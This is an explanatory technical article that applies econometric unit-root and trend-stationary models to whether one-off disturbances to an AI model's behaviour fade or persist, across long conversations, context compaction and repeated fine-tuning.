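# Whether one-off disturbances to an AI model's behaviour fade or last: unit-root and trend-stationary persistence in long sessions and repeated fine-tuning

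## Two kinds of series and what counts as a shock

A time series is a run of measurements of one quantity at successive steps, such as a country's output each year. Its persistence is how much a disturbance at one step still affects later steps. Researchers can produce a time series for an AI model by scoring its behaviour repeatedly during a conversation or a course of training. Suppose an AI agent, a language model that uses tools such as a file editor, is working through a long task. At turn 10 (a turn is one message and the reply to it), the user insults the agent, misleads it, or asks it to play another character for a single reply, and then returns to the task. The disturbance persists to the extent that the agent's behaviour at turn 500 differs from what it would have been without turn 10.

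The difference may have shrunk to nothing, or all of it may remain, with everything since turn 10 starting from the altered position. Statisticians model the first case as a trend-stationary series, which returns to a fixed level or trend line after a shock, and the second as a series with a unit root, which carries the whole of each shock forward. For AI models, both are hypotheses, and both could be wrong.

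### The two models

Let y_t be the score at step t, for instance how curt the agent's reply is on some fixed scale. The trend-stationary model is

y_t = α + βt + u_t, where u_t = ρu_(t−1) + ε_t

Here α + βt is the trend line, with starting level α and slope β, and u_t is the deviation from that line. The new disturbance at step t is ε_t, which is random and unrelated to earlier disturbances, with mean zero and variance σ². The persistence coefficient ρ is the share of a deviation that remains one step later. If ρ is 0.9, a tenth of any deviation disappears at each step. This is a restoring force, since larger deviations are pulled back toward the line by larger amounts.

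The unit-root model is

y_t = β + y_(t−1) + ε_t

In a unit-root series, each value is the previous value plus a constant step β and a new disturbance, so the series has no fixed line to return to. This is a random walk. *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series* (Stock and Watson, 1988) describes a random change in such a trend as a new base for later growth. The name "unit root" comes from the coefficient of exactly 1 on y_(t−1). Setting ρ to 1 in the trend-stationary model produces the random walk, so the two models differ only in the value of ρ.

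The impulse response is the difference, at each later step, between a run with the shock and the same run without it. For a shock of size 1, it equals ρ^h after h steps, so it stays at 1 when ρ = 1. The half-life is the number of steps until half the shock is gone, which is ln 0.5 / ln ρ for ρ between 0 and 1. The last column of the table covers the 490 steps from turn 10 to turn 500.

| ρ | Half-life in steps | Left after 20 steps | Left after 490 steps |
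|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | about a millionth | nothing measurable |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 12% | nothing measurable |
| 0.99 | 69 | 82% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 98% | 61% |
| 1 | infinite | 100% | 100% |

If an agent has ρ = 0.99, an experimenter who insults it and stops watching after 20 turns will see little recovery and may well call the effect permanent, even though it would have almost vanished by turn 500. Any claim of permanence therefore needs a stated horizon. A finite record can support the claim that an effect did not measurably fade within 500 turns, but not the claim that it never will. For a score that runs from 0 to 100, a unit root can only describe a limited stretch of steps, because a true random walk would eventually leave the scale.

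Ruling out a unit root can be just as inconclusive. In *An Unbiased Appraisal of Purchasing Power Parity*, Cashin and McDermott (2003) studied how long price-adjusted exchange rates stay away from their long-run level, using monthly figures for 20 industrial countries from 1973 to 2002. Based on a standard economic model, they expected substantial convergence within one to two years. For Japan, the conventional estimate of ρ was 0.990, which implies fading with a half-life of 69 months, far slower than the model predicts. Conventional estimates also tend to make fading look faster than it is. Correcting for this raised Japan's coefficient by only 0.01, to 1.000, which made the half-life infinite.

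The half-life formula also assumes that the same share of the deviation disappears at every step. If a shock instead fades quickly at first and then more and more slowly, as in power-law decay, no single half-life describes it.

The two models also differ in how forecast error grows. In a random walk, every future disturbance adds to the error and none fades, so the forecast-error variance h steps ahead is hσ². In a trend-stationary series, old disturbances fade, so the variance rises towards a limit of σ²/(1−ρ²), which is about 5.3σ² for ρ = 0.9 and 50σ² for ρ = 0.99. If a hundred copies of one session continued from the same state, their scores would spread apart for a while and then stop spreading if behaviour were trend-stationary, but would keep spreading if it had a unit root.

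The contrast is small over short stretches. After 20 steps, the variance is 20σ² for the random walk and 16.6σ² for ρ = 0.99. The contrast also depends on knowing α, β and ρ. Clements and Hendry (2000) show in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models* that when a forecaster estimates the trend from a record of fixed length, estimation errors make the variance grow with the square of the horizon in both models.

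### Where the distinction came from

Economists took up this question because of recessions. Textbooks had described output as growing along a steady trend, with each recession a temporary dip below it. Nelson and Plosser (1982), in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, tested fourteen annual US series, most of them covering many decades. According to Stock and Watson, they could not reject a unit root in output, wages, prices, monetary variables or asset prices, and unemployment was the only exception. Failing to reject a unit root does not show that one exists, but the results were enough to cast doubt on the textbook view.

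Campbell and Mankiw (1987), in *Are Output Fluctuations Transitory?*, asked how much a forecaster should lower the estimate of output five or ten years ahead when output comes in 1 percent below what its past predicted. On the older view, the estimate should hardly change. Using quarterly US data from 1947 to 1985, they estimated that the long-range forecast should fall by more than 1 percent. In most of the models they fitted, the effect settled at between 1.3 and 1.9 times the original surprise. In three others it died out slowly, with 40 to 60 percent left after five years. They also cautioned that in models richer than the random walk, a unit root means only that some part of each shock lasts, and that part can be small, so the size of the lasting effect matters more than whether the series has a unit root.

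The dispute resumed during the 2008–09 recession, as the Atlanta Fed's *Dueling forecasts* (2009) describes. The economist Greg Mankiw doubted the US administration's forecast of fast growth because output may have a unit root. Paul Krugman replied that this ignored the kind of shock involved. A productivity slowdown might last, he argued, but a severe recession leaves workers and factories idle, and high unemployment tends to fall. David Altig, research director at the Atlanta Fed, agreed that unemployment tends to fall but asked what level it falls to. The rate had averaged 5 percent before the 1973–75 recession and took a couple of decades to return to that level.

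Krugman's objection also applies to AI agents. An insult and a false statement about the task are different kinds of shock. They may fade at different rates, and one or both may not fade at all.

The statistical argument about output was never fully settled. Christiano and Eichenbaum asked whether economists know if output has a unit root and whether they should care, and answered, "No, and maybe not." *Deterministic vs. Stochastic Trend in U.S. GNP, Yet Again* disagreed, arguing that tests over long enough spans can be informative. The tests have problems with short records, and AI sessions usually produce short ones.

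### A single lasting step

Some series fit neither model well because they are stable except for one jump. Papell and Prodan, in *Long-Term Effects of the Great Recession*, fitted such a pattern to US output, using actual figures to 2014 and official projections to 2025. Their model had one downward step in 2008 and the same growth rate before and after it. If the projections held, output would stay 7.2 percent below its old path for good while growing as fast as before. This is a level shift, and in symbols it adds one term to the trend-stationary model:

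y_t = α + κ·S_t + βt + u_t

S_t is 0 up to the date of the step and 1 afterwards, and κ is the size of the step. *Pitfalls and Opportunities* (Campbell and Perron, 1991) relates this pattern to the distinction between rare "big shocks", which move the trend line itself, and "regular shocks", which occur in every period. On that view, the unit-root question concerns only the regular shocks.

A unit root and a level shift look the same after a single insult, because the agent is just as curt at turn 500 as at turn 11. An experiment with one shock per session therefore cannot distinguish them, however long it runs. A second disturbance is needed, such as a compliment or a misunderstanding at turn 50. If the score has a unit root, the full effect of that disturbance also lasts. If the insult caused a level shift, the effect fades and the score returns to its new, curter level. The remedy differs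 as well. An equal and opposite push cancels a shock to a random walk, but after a level shift an ordinary push fades, and only one large enough to cause another shift restores the old level.

### Turns, rounds and what can carry a shock

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text it is given. It does this using its weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, set by training. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so any effect of turn 10 that remains at turn 500 must have come through text or other stored records.

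The context window is the largest amount of text that a model can take in at once. It has to hold the whole conversation and the system prompt, which is the text where a developer states the model's role and rules. The software normally supplies the system prompt again on every turn. A system prompt is one kind of anchor, meaning text that states the intended role or goal, and a reminder in the middle of a conversation is another. In an agentic session, the model also takes actions, such as opening files and running commands. It reads each result and chooses the next step, sometimes hundreds of times with few human messages in between, and all of this adds text to the context window.

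The context window eventually fills, but even before then, a model recalls information from its context less accurately as the context grows, according to a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The guide recommends compaction, clearing old tool results, and memory. Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter summary so that work can continue. In the case of the insulted agent, the summary may omit the insult, or it may reduce an angry sentence to a flat remark that the user was dissatisfied, which then stands near the top of everything that follows. Memory, which consists of notes that the software keeps outside the window, can carry such a remark into a later session.

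Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Developers often fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and the second clock counts each complete run as one round. A shock on this clock could be one round of training on rude replies, followed by rounds on ordinary material. As before, the question is how much ruder the model is five rounds later than it would have been without the rude round. The carrier is now the weights, which can also hold a change that ordinary tests of behaviour miss.

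Half-lives measured in turns are not comparable to half-lives measured in fine-tuning rounds. Seven turns may take a few minutes, while seven rounds may take months. A shock within a session normally ends with the session, whatever the value of ρ. It can outlast the session through stored memory, or it can enter the series measured in rounds if a developer later puts the transcript into training data.

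Either clock needs a score. Some researchers count particular behaviours, such as refusals. Others use the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a model with probabilities q and a reference with probabilities p it is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · ln(q(y)/p(y))

where the sum runs over the possible outputs y. Suppose the reference would open its reply in a friendly way with probability 0.9 and curtly with probability 0.1, and after the insult the agent's probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is then 0.51. With identical probabilities it would be 0. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compute such a figure at each turn, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the reference and the user's original goal always in front of it. The measure covers everything the model might have said and so depends less on the luck of one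 reply. It gives no direction, though. A turn toward rudeness and a turn toward flattery can produce the same number.

To measure an impulse response, researchers need to compare a run with the same run without the shock, and a reference model does not replace that comparison either. Economists cannot observe the United States of 2009 without its recession, but researchers on AI models can come close to such a comparison because software can copy a session. In a forked run, two copies continue from the same state at turn 9, and only one receives the insult. The average difference between the copies over many such pairs is the impulse response.

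Copies also solve a measurement problem, because asking the agent about its role in the middle of its work would itself be a disturbance. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for long coding sessions, takes snapshots at set points, some chosen to coincide with compactions, and questions only the copy. It also asks the model the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length, to separate the effect of a long context from that of the session's content.

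### Shock, pressure, removed anchor and drift

A shock is a one-off disturbance that someone then withdraws. The insult at turn 10 counts as a shock even though its words stay in the context window, because no new insult arrives and the remaining text is one way the effect may last. An instruction to answer as a pirate from now on does not count, because it stays in force, and an agent that still talks like a pirate at turn 500 is only following it. A brief role counts as a shock only if the user ends it.

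Continued pressure is a push repeated at every step. In one experiment, Dongre and colleagues told models to write exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, then over eight turns asked with growing insistence for a conversational style and personal anecdotes. Such pressure can make temporary effects look permanent. If a constant push c acts on a trend-stationary series at every step, the series settles at a distance of c/(1−ρ) from its trend line, which is 10c for ρ = 0.9, and stays there for as long as the push continues, even though the effect of each individual push fades. The offset starts to shrink once the push stops. In a series with a unit root, the same push adds c at every step without limit, and when the push stops, the series stays at the level it has reached.

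Losing an anchor differs from other shocks because it changes the conditions for every later shock. For example, compaction might drop a rule the user set at turn 1. If the rule had set the level of behaviour, its loss changes α and looks like a level shift. If the rule had pulled behaviour back to its usual level after disturbances, its loss moves ρ closer to 1, and later disturbances last longer than earlier ones. If an agent is insulted at turn 10 and loses such a rule at turn 200, a simple before-and-after comparison at turn 500 would attribute the effects of both events to the insult. Comparing forked runs separates these effects, provided both copies lose the rule.

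"Drift" has two meanings. In writing on AI, it usually means any gradual departure from the intended behaviour. Dongre and colleagues, for example, use "context drift" for a model's movement away from the user's goal over the turns. In statistics, the drift of a random walk is its average step, the constant β. Stock and Watson give the example of US output, which grew 3.0 percent a year from 1951 to 1986. A random walk with β = 0 has no drift in the statistical sense but still wanders, and after 400 steps its typical distance from the start is 20σ, where σ is the standard deviation of one step. A trend-stationary series can move steadily away from its starting point even though the effect of every shock fades. For example, an agent's replies could grow slightly curter at each turn for 500 turns while an insult at turn 10 has no lasting effect.

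## What theory predicts for conversations and for training

The half-life formula suits a system whose next state depends only on its present one. A conversation doesn't fit that description, because the insult at turn 10 and every reply since then stay in the context window, and the model processes them all again before it produces turn 500. Training fits better, since each step starts from the current weights and uses earlier examples only if a developer supplies them again.

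Simple models of conversations and of training therefore predict different patterns. The derivations are illustrations that leave out most of what happens inside a language model, but each gives a prediction that an experiment could contradict.

### A conversation that copies its own average

Let y_t be the distance between the agent's curtness at turn t and its usual level, and let m_t be the average of y_1 to y_t. Suppose that each reply copies a share φ of the average of all earlier turns and adds a new disturbance:

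y_t = φ·m_(t−1) + ε_t

The average at turn t combines t−1 old turns with one new one, so

m_t = [(t−1)·m_(t−1) + y_t]/t = [1 − (1−φ)/t]·m_(t−1) + ε_t/t

A shock of size 1 at turn s raises the average by 1/s. Every later turn j multiplies what remains by 1 − (1−φ)/j, a factor that creeps closer to 1 as the session goes on. The product of these factors from turn s+1 to turn t is close to (s/t)^(1−φ), which makes the effect on the average at turn t about

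(1/s)·(s/t)^(1−φ)

The next reply shows φ times that amount. For a shock at turn 10, the model gives the following shares of the original disturbance.

| φ | Left in the reply at turn 11 | Left in the reply at turn 500 | Turn by which the effect on the average has halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.7% | 40 |
| 0.7 | 7% | 2.2% | 101 |
| 0.9 | 9% | 6.1% | 10,240 |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | never |

At φ = 0.9, more than nine tenths of the disturbance disappears in one turn, but most of the remainder is still there 490 turns later. An experimenter who measured only turn 11 would report a near-complete recovery. The remainder fades as a power law. At φ = 0.5, its first halving takes 30 turns, the second 120 and the third 480.

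When φ = 1, the effect never fades, but the series does not wander off as a random walk does. The average follows m_t = m_(t−1) + ε_t/t, so each new disturbance enters it with less weight than the one before. Its variance is σ²(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which stays below 1.65σ² however long the session lasts, whereas a random walk's variance would reach 500σ² by turn 500. A shock at turn s permanently shifts the score by only 1/s of the shock's size. The series therefore neither has a unit root nor returns to a fixed level, even though the average has a coefficient of exactly 1 on its own past.

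The effect of a shock also depends on the turn s at which it occurs. At any later turn, the effect is proportional to s^(−φ), so with φ = 0.9 an insult at turn 10 has about eight times the effect of the same insult at turn 100.

In the model, almost all of the effect that the curt reply at turn 10 still has at turn 500 comes from later replies that copied the curtness and passed it on. The reply itself is one turn in 500, so it directly contributes 0.002 to the average, while its total effect on the average with φ = 0.9 is 0.068. Deleting turn 10 from the history at that stage would therefore change very little.

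### Pólya's urn and the weight of early turns

The case φ = 1 is a version of Pólya's urn, an old problem in probability. An urn holds one black ball and one red ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of black balls settles at a value that differs from urn to urn, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Early draws affect this value most. Drawing black first moves the share from 1/2 to 2/3, while drawing black from an urn of a thousand balls barely changes it.

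A model that learns correctly from examples can behave like such an urn when it learns from its own output. *BayesBench* (2026), a set of tests of how models update on evidence, compares their predictions of coin flips with those of an ideal observer who starts out knowing nothing about the coin. After t flips with n heads, the ideal probability of heads is (1 + n)/(2 + t), which is also the share of black balls in Pólya's urn after n black draws out of t. With a real coin, this estimate approaches the true probability of heads. If the model generates each flip itself and adds it to the history, there is no true probability to approach, and the first few flips largely determine where the estimate settles. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) also links Pólya's urn to controlled studies of prompting.

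Mathematicians have studied the case of φ below 1 as the elephant random walk. At each step the walker picks one of its earlier steps at random, repeats it with probability p, and does the opposite with probability 1−p. Its expected next step is 2p−1 times the average of all earlier steps, so φ = 2p−1. Baur and Bertoin (2016) show in *Elephant Random Walks and their connection to Pólya-type urns* that the walk behaves exactly like the difference between the numbers of black and red balls in an urn where the added ball matches the drawn one with probability p. The expected position after n steps grows as n^(2p−1). Dividing by n gives an expected average step that shrinks as n^(−(1−φ)), the same power law as in the conversation model.

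Their results also include a threshold at φ = 1/2. Below it, the effect of an early step fades faster than the random variation in the average, so it eventually becomes too small to detect against the noise. Above it, the two fade at the same rate, so the effect can remain detectable indefinitely even as it shrinks towards zero.

Fang (2025), in *How long does it take an Elephant Random Walk to forget*, calculated how long a walker forced to take its first k steps in one direction needs to return to its starting point. Rewritten in terms of φ, the result is that this time grows as k raised to the power 2(1−φ)/(1−2φ), which is k² when φ = 0 and k⁶ when φ = 0.4. Ignoring constant factors, a walker forced to take 32 steps would need roughly a thousand steps to return in the first case and roughly a billion in the second. At φ = 1/2, the time grows exponentially in k. Above 1/2, a single forced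 first step shifts the long-run outcome. If conversations resembled this process, an agent that had been curt for its first 32 turns could take far longer to recover than any session lasts.

### How much models copy, and from how far back

The conversation model depends on φ being well above zero and on all earlier turns having equal weight. The evidence supports the first assumption for some AI models and counts against the second.

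Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and found that accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. They counted a turn as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so errors carried forward in the total do not explain the decline. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but also got worse as errors were added.

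Versions of the Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer, however, stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong, which corresponds to φ near zero. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text in front of them, and the software removes their earlier reasoning from the history. The experiment varied the average quality of the history, which a reply copies in the conversation model. It did not measure how long a single planted error affects later answers, and an arithmetic slip may not spread in the same way as a rude tone.

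In two studies, language models' predictions fit best when older observations counted less than recent ones. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed small open models 100 coin flips, with heads coming up 75 percent of the time in the first half and 25 percent in the second. They then fitted a discount factor γ to the models' predictions. Each new flip multiplies the weight of every earlier flip by γ, so all flips count equally when γ = 1. The fitted values ran from 0.31 for an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, which means a flip lost half its weight after 0.6 to 7.4 further flips. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found values below 1 for every model they tested on loaded dice and on numbers drawn around a shifting mean.

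Both experiments changed the odds halfway through, which makes forgetting useful. A model that retained all the earlier evidence but allowed for a change in the odds would also appear to discount the past. The fits may therefore overstate how quickly models forget in a stable session.

If discounting does carry over to behaviour, it changes the prediction. Let each reply copy a share φ of a discounted average w_t, where w_t = γ·w_(t−1) + (1−γ)·y_t. Substituting y_t = φ·w_(t−1) + ε_t gives

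w_t = ρ·w_(t−1) + (1−γ)·ε_t, with ρ = 1 − (1−γ)(1−φ)

This is the ordinary autoregression behind the half-life formula. With γ = 0.88, close to the value for Llama-3.1-8B, and φ = 0.9, ρ is 0.988 and the half-life is 57 turns. With φ = 1, ρ is 1 and the average becomes a random walk, in which a shock at any turn has a permanent effect of 1−γ times its size. Forgetting old text therefore doesn't prevent lasting effects when φ = 1, because newer replies have already copied the original reply by the time it loses its weight.

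The assumption of a straight-line response may also fail. In *BayesBench*, smaller models often kept their predictions too close to the middle, while larger ones frequently pushed them further towards 0 or 1 than the evidence justified. A model that overshot in this way and took its own output as input would amplify a small early imbalance. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* describes a related model of online recommendations, in which clicks on two items even out if reinforcement is weaker than proportional, but eventually all go to one item if it is stronger. In an agent, this stronger reinforcement would make the curtness grow until it reached a new stable level, which is closer to a level shift than to slow fading.

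### What anchors, windows and compaction change

An anchor can enter the conversation model in two ways, with opposite results. Suppose first that a system prompt counts as much as k turns of conversation and that each reply copies the average of everything in the window. The prompt's share of that average is k/(k+t), which shrinks as the session grows. By the same derivation as before, a shock at turn s still has a permanent effect, but a smaller one, 1/(k+s) of the original shock instead of 1/s. With k = 20, an insult at turn 10 permanently leaves a thirtieth of its effect instead of a tenth.

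The shock fades only if the anchor keeps a constant share of the influence, equal to 1−φ. A reminder that returns every ten turns and counts as much as one turn would have a share of 1/11, so φ would be 0.91. About 70 percent of the shock's effect on the average at turn 10 would remain at turn 500. Software that supplies the system prompt on every turn normally puts a single copy at the top, so it is an open question whether the prompt's influence stays constant or shrinks as the text below it grows. The bounded-drift recurrence that Dongre and colleagues use for conversations assumes that the pull depends on the current divergence and is not diluted as the text grows.

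A sliding window that keeps only the last W turns removes the special weight of early shocks but raises the weight of late ones. With φ = 0.9, 0.2 percent of a shock at turn 400 carries over to the next reply if the full history is in view, compared with 4.5 percent if the window is 20 turns. With the 20-turn window, the effect then fades with a half-life of about 70 turns. It lasts long after the original reply has left the window because the replies still in view carry some of it. With φ = 1, a share of 2/(W+1) of the shock is permanent.

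In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, shorter context windows helped Gemma3-12B keep a running total for more turns. The task suited shorter windows because the model needed only the latest total. An agent that received its instructions in turn 1 could lose them along with the errors.

Compaction both rewrites the history and resets its length. Suppose software replaces 200 turns with a summary that counts as much as five. If the summary omits the curtness, the shock ends there. If it preserves the average exactly, the shock survives, but new turns dilute it much faster. With φ = 0.5, 13 percent of the shock's effect at turn 200 remains at turn 500, compared with 63 percent without compaction. Compaction also makes the session as sensitive to new shocks as one only five turns long. A disturbance on the next turn moves the average by a sixth of its size, compared with 1/201 without compaction.

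Forked runs could test these predictions. Researchers could apply the same disturbance at turn 10, turn 50 or turn 200 and compare the disturbed and undisturbed copies up to turn 500. If all turns count equally and φ is 0.9, the turn-10 disturbance should have about 15 times the effect of the turn-200 disturbance at turn 500, and each effect should follow a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A larger effect from the turn-200 disturbance would refute equal weights. Fading by a constant share per turn would favour discounting. If deleting only the disturbed reply once the session reached turn 500 removed the whole effect, that would refute the idea that later replies carry it.

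### Gradient descent as an autoregression

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model fits its training examples. Near a minimum, the loss for a single weight w looks like a bowl, ½h(w − w*)², where w* is the best value and the curvature h is the steepness of the bowl. Gradient descent subtracts the learning rate η times the slope, h(w − w*). If d is the distance from the minimum, one step gives

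d_(t+1) = (1 − ηh)·d_t

The persistence coefficient is therefore ρ = 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a curvature of 100, ρ is 0.999 and half the deviation disappears in 693 steps. With a curvature of 1, halving it takes about 69,000 steps. If the curvature is zero, the new examples fit equally well at any value of the weight, so nothing pulls the weight back. ρ is then 1, and the weight has a unit root.

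When persistence is measured per round of fine-tuning, the coefficient has to cover every step in the round. After a round of 1,000 steps, 37 percent of a deviation remains where the curvature is 100, 99 percent where it is 1, and all of it where it is 0. One round of training on rude replies would disturb many directions at once, and later rounds would undo each at its own rate. The total deviation could therefore fall quickly at first and then almost stop, even though each part fades at a constant rate or not at all. For example, if a third of the deviation has a half-life of 10 steps, another third has a half-life of 1,000 steps and the rest is permanent, 64 percent remains after 100 steps and 33 percent after 10,000. The decay of such a mixture is easy to mistake for a power law.

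Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, derive an exact version for linear models that train on each data set until they fit it perfectly. The deviation after round t is

d_t = P_t·d_(t−1)

where P_t is a projection. It removes the part of the deviation that affects predictions on the new data and leaves the rest untouched. Take a model with two weights that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose that the rude round has pushed w₂ up by 1. If x₂ is zero in every later example, the error in w₂ never affects a prediction, so training never corrects it. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the later examples, training restores their sum by moving both weights down by a half. The predictions on those examples are perfect again, but w₂ is still half a unit too high and w₁ is now half a unit too low. Any test in which x₁ and x₂ differ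 would reveal both errors. This is a hidden trace in its simplest form.

Evron and colleagues proved that when a model trains repeatedly on the same few data sets, and one set of weights can fit them all, its average error on data sets seen earlier falls towards zero. For a model with d weights, the rate is at most d/k after k rounds in random order. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) gives a rate that does not depend on the number of weights. While these errors disappear, the weights can still approach the full solution arbitrarily slowly, so behaviour could recover long before the weights do.

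Large networks appear to have many nearly flat directions. Their curvatures typically cluster densely near zero, with a few much larger values. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the cluster in fully connected networks to changes that leave the network's function almost the same, such as doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's. A shock in such a direction can last for ever without affecting behaviour. The directions that matter for persistence are flat on the new data but steep on some other input, such as a prompt that invites rudeness when the later rounds of training contained no such prompts.

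Random noise in training should produce the same contrast between curved and flat directions. The noise arises because developers estimate the slope from small random batches of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) derived that the variance of the weights levels off in curved directions, like the variance of forecast errors in a trend-stationary series. In nearly flat directions it grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it does for a random walk. Their experiments on image and language networks showed the same separation. The derivation assumes that the noise is roughly proportional to the curvature, so the weights should wander slowly in the flat directions.

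The bowl shape may be the weakest assumption. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the curvatures of an open 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model on Wikipedia text and found some large negative ones. A negative h makes 1 − ηh greater than 1. With h = −100 and the learning rate used above, a deviation would double about every 693 steps until the weights reached a region with a different shape, where they might settle at a new level. The estimate is only indicative, since it covers one model on one small data set and the researchers did not know what data OpenAI had trained the model on.

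An experiment could test the projection account by fine-tuning a model to be rude, then training it further on material unrelated to tone, such as arithmetic. If the rudeness lasted through arithmetic but disappeared after training on polite conversation, that would support the account. If arithmetic removed the rudeness as fast as polite conversation did, either training on arithmetic changes the model along far more directions than the subject suggests, or something other than projection is removing the rudeness.

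### Weight decay, replay and KL penalties

Developers often add other influences on the model besides the new data, such as weight decay. The table compares them at a learning rate of 0.00001. The curvatures are invented for the example, so only the figure for weight decay applies generally at these settings.

| Source of the pull | ρ per step | Half-life in steps | Pulls toward |
|---|---|---|---|
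| New data, curvature 100 | 0.999 | 693 | the best fit to the new data |
| New data, curvature 0 | 1 | infinite | nothing |
| Weight decay of 0.1 | 0.999999 | 693,000 | zero |
| Old data as 1% of each batch, curvature 100 on the old data | 0.99999 | 69,300 | the best fit to the old data |
| KL penalty of strength 0.1, sensitivity 100 | 0.9999 | 6,930 | the reference model |

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. According to *Straight to Zero* (2025), developers of language models typically set λ to 0.1. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) shows that under AdamW, a common training method, the weights amount to a moving average of past updates that reaches back about 1/(ηλ) steps. With a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.00001, that is a million steps, so a round of 5,000 steps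 would remove only half a percent of a shock. In an initial training run with a learning rate of 0.0003, the half-life would be about 23,000 steps, short enough for much of a shock to fade during the run.

Weight decay also pulls weights toward zero rather than toward their original values. Suppose a weight was 0.50 and the rude round moved it to 0.52. After 693,000 steps of decay alone, it would be 0.26, compared with 0.25 in a copy that never had the rude round. The difference between the copies has halved, but it is still 4 percent of the weight, and both copies are now far from the original model. The exception is fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, because the model is unchanged when the added weights are zero.

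Replay mixes some of the original training data into the new rounds. If the old data make up a share r of each batch, the curvature becomes (1−r)·h_new + r·h_old. This is above zero even where the loss on the new data is flat, as long as the loss on the old data is curved there. A small r can turn a unit root into a slow recovery, but replay restores only what the old data cover. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that replay helped most when the new material differed greatly from the original training data, as with mathematics, and less when it was closer to that data, as with Wikipedia.

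A KL penalty adds to the loss a multiple b of the divergence between the model's output probabilities and those of a reference model. Close to the reference, the divergence is approximately ½F·d², where d is now the distance from the reference and F, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the probabilities are to the weight. The penalty thus acts like an extra bowl of curvature bF centred on the reference:

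ρ = 1 − η(h + bF)

If the loss on the new data has its minimum elsewhere, the weight settles between the two minima. The penalty has no effect where F is zero on the prompts used in training, so it may not affect a change that appears only with a special input.

The choice of reference model matters just as much. If every round uses the original model as the reference, the penalty works against the rude round's effects. If each round instead uses its own starting model, the penalty discourages the rounds after the rude one from moving away from rudeness, and so helps preserve what it might otherwise have removed. Comparing the two arrangements over several rounds would test this directly. Some researchers also propose that, even without replay or a penalty, a model's earlier training pulls it back towards its earlier behaviour, an effect they call elasticity.

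These values of ρ assume plain gradient descent. AdamW rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a large deviation may shrink by a roughly fixed amount per step instead of a fixed fraction. Finding such linear recovery in an experiment would rule out the simple formula, but not a restoring force.

### Training on a model's own outputs

Training can also reuse a model's output as input, as a conversation does, when a developer repeatedly trains the next version of a model on text generated by the last. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2026) recounts that Shumailov and colleagues formally described the resulting loss of quality and variety in 2024, under the name model collapse. Rare patterns disappear first, while average performance still looks stable.

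The standard illustration replaces the model with a bell curve. Draw n numbers from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², fit a new curve to them, draw n numbers from that, and so on. The average of n draws misses the true mean by a random amount with variance σ²/n, which gives

μ_t = μ_(t−1) + e_t, where e_t has variance σ²/n

If σ² stays fixed, the mean follows a random walk, the case that *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) analyses. With 100 draws per round, the mean typically moves one standard deviation in 100 rounds. An outside shock to the mean, such as one round of rude examples, persists in full because each later round draws its data around the current mean. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) adds that a biased fitting method pushes the walk steadily in one direction, which statisticians call drift.

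*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that if the variance is refitted as well, it shrinks to zero with probability 1. With 100 draws per round, a typical chain loses half its variance in about 69 rounds. As the variance falls, the mean moves in smaller steps and settles at an arbitrary point. The average squared error over many chains still grows without limit, because a few increasingly rare chains travel extremely far. A researcher who followed one chain could correctly conclude that its mean had stabilised, even though nothing had pulled it back.

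Ott proved for two simplified settings, linear regression and fitting a bell curve, that collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or earlier data stay in the training set. The effect of keeping all the data is easy to derive when σ² is fixed. After t rounds, the newest batch is only one of t, so its error moves the mean by e_t/t instead of e_t, and the total variance never exceeds 1.65σ²/n. This matches the conversation model with φ = 1, including the sum of squares. Although the variance is bounded, a shock at round 10 permanently shifts the mean by a tenth of the shock's size.

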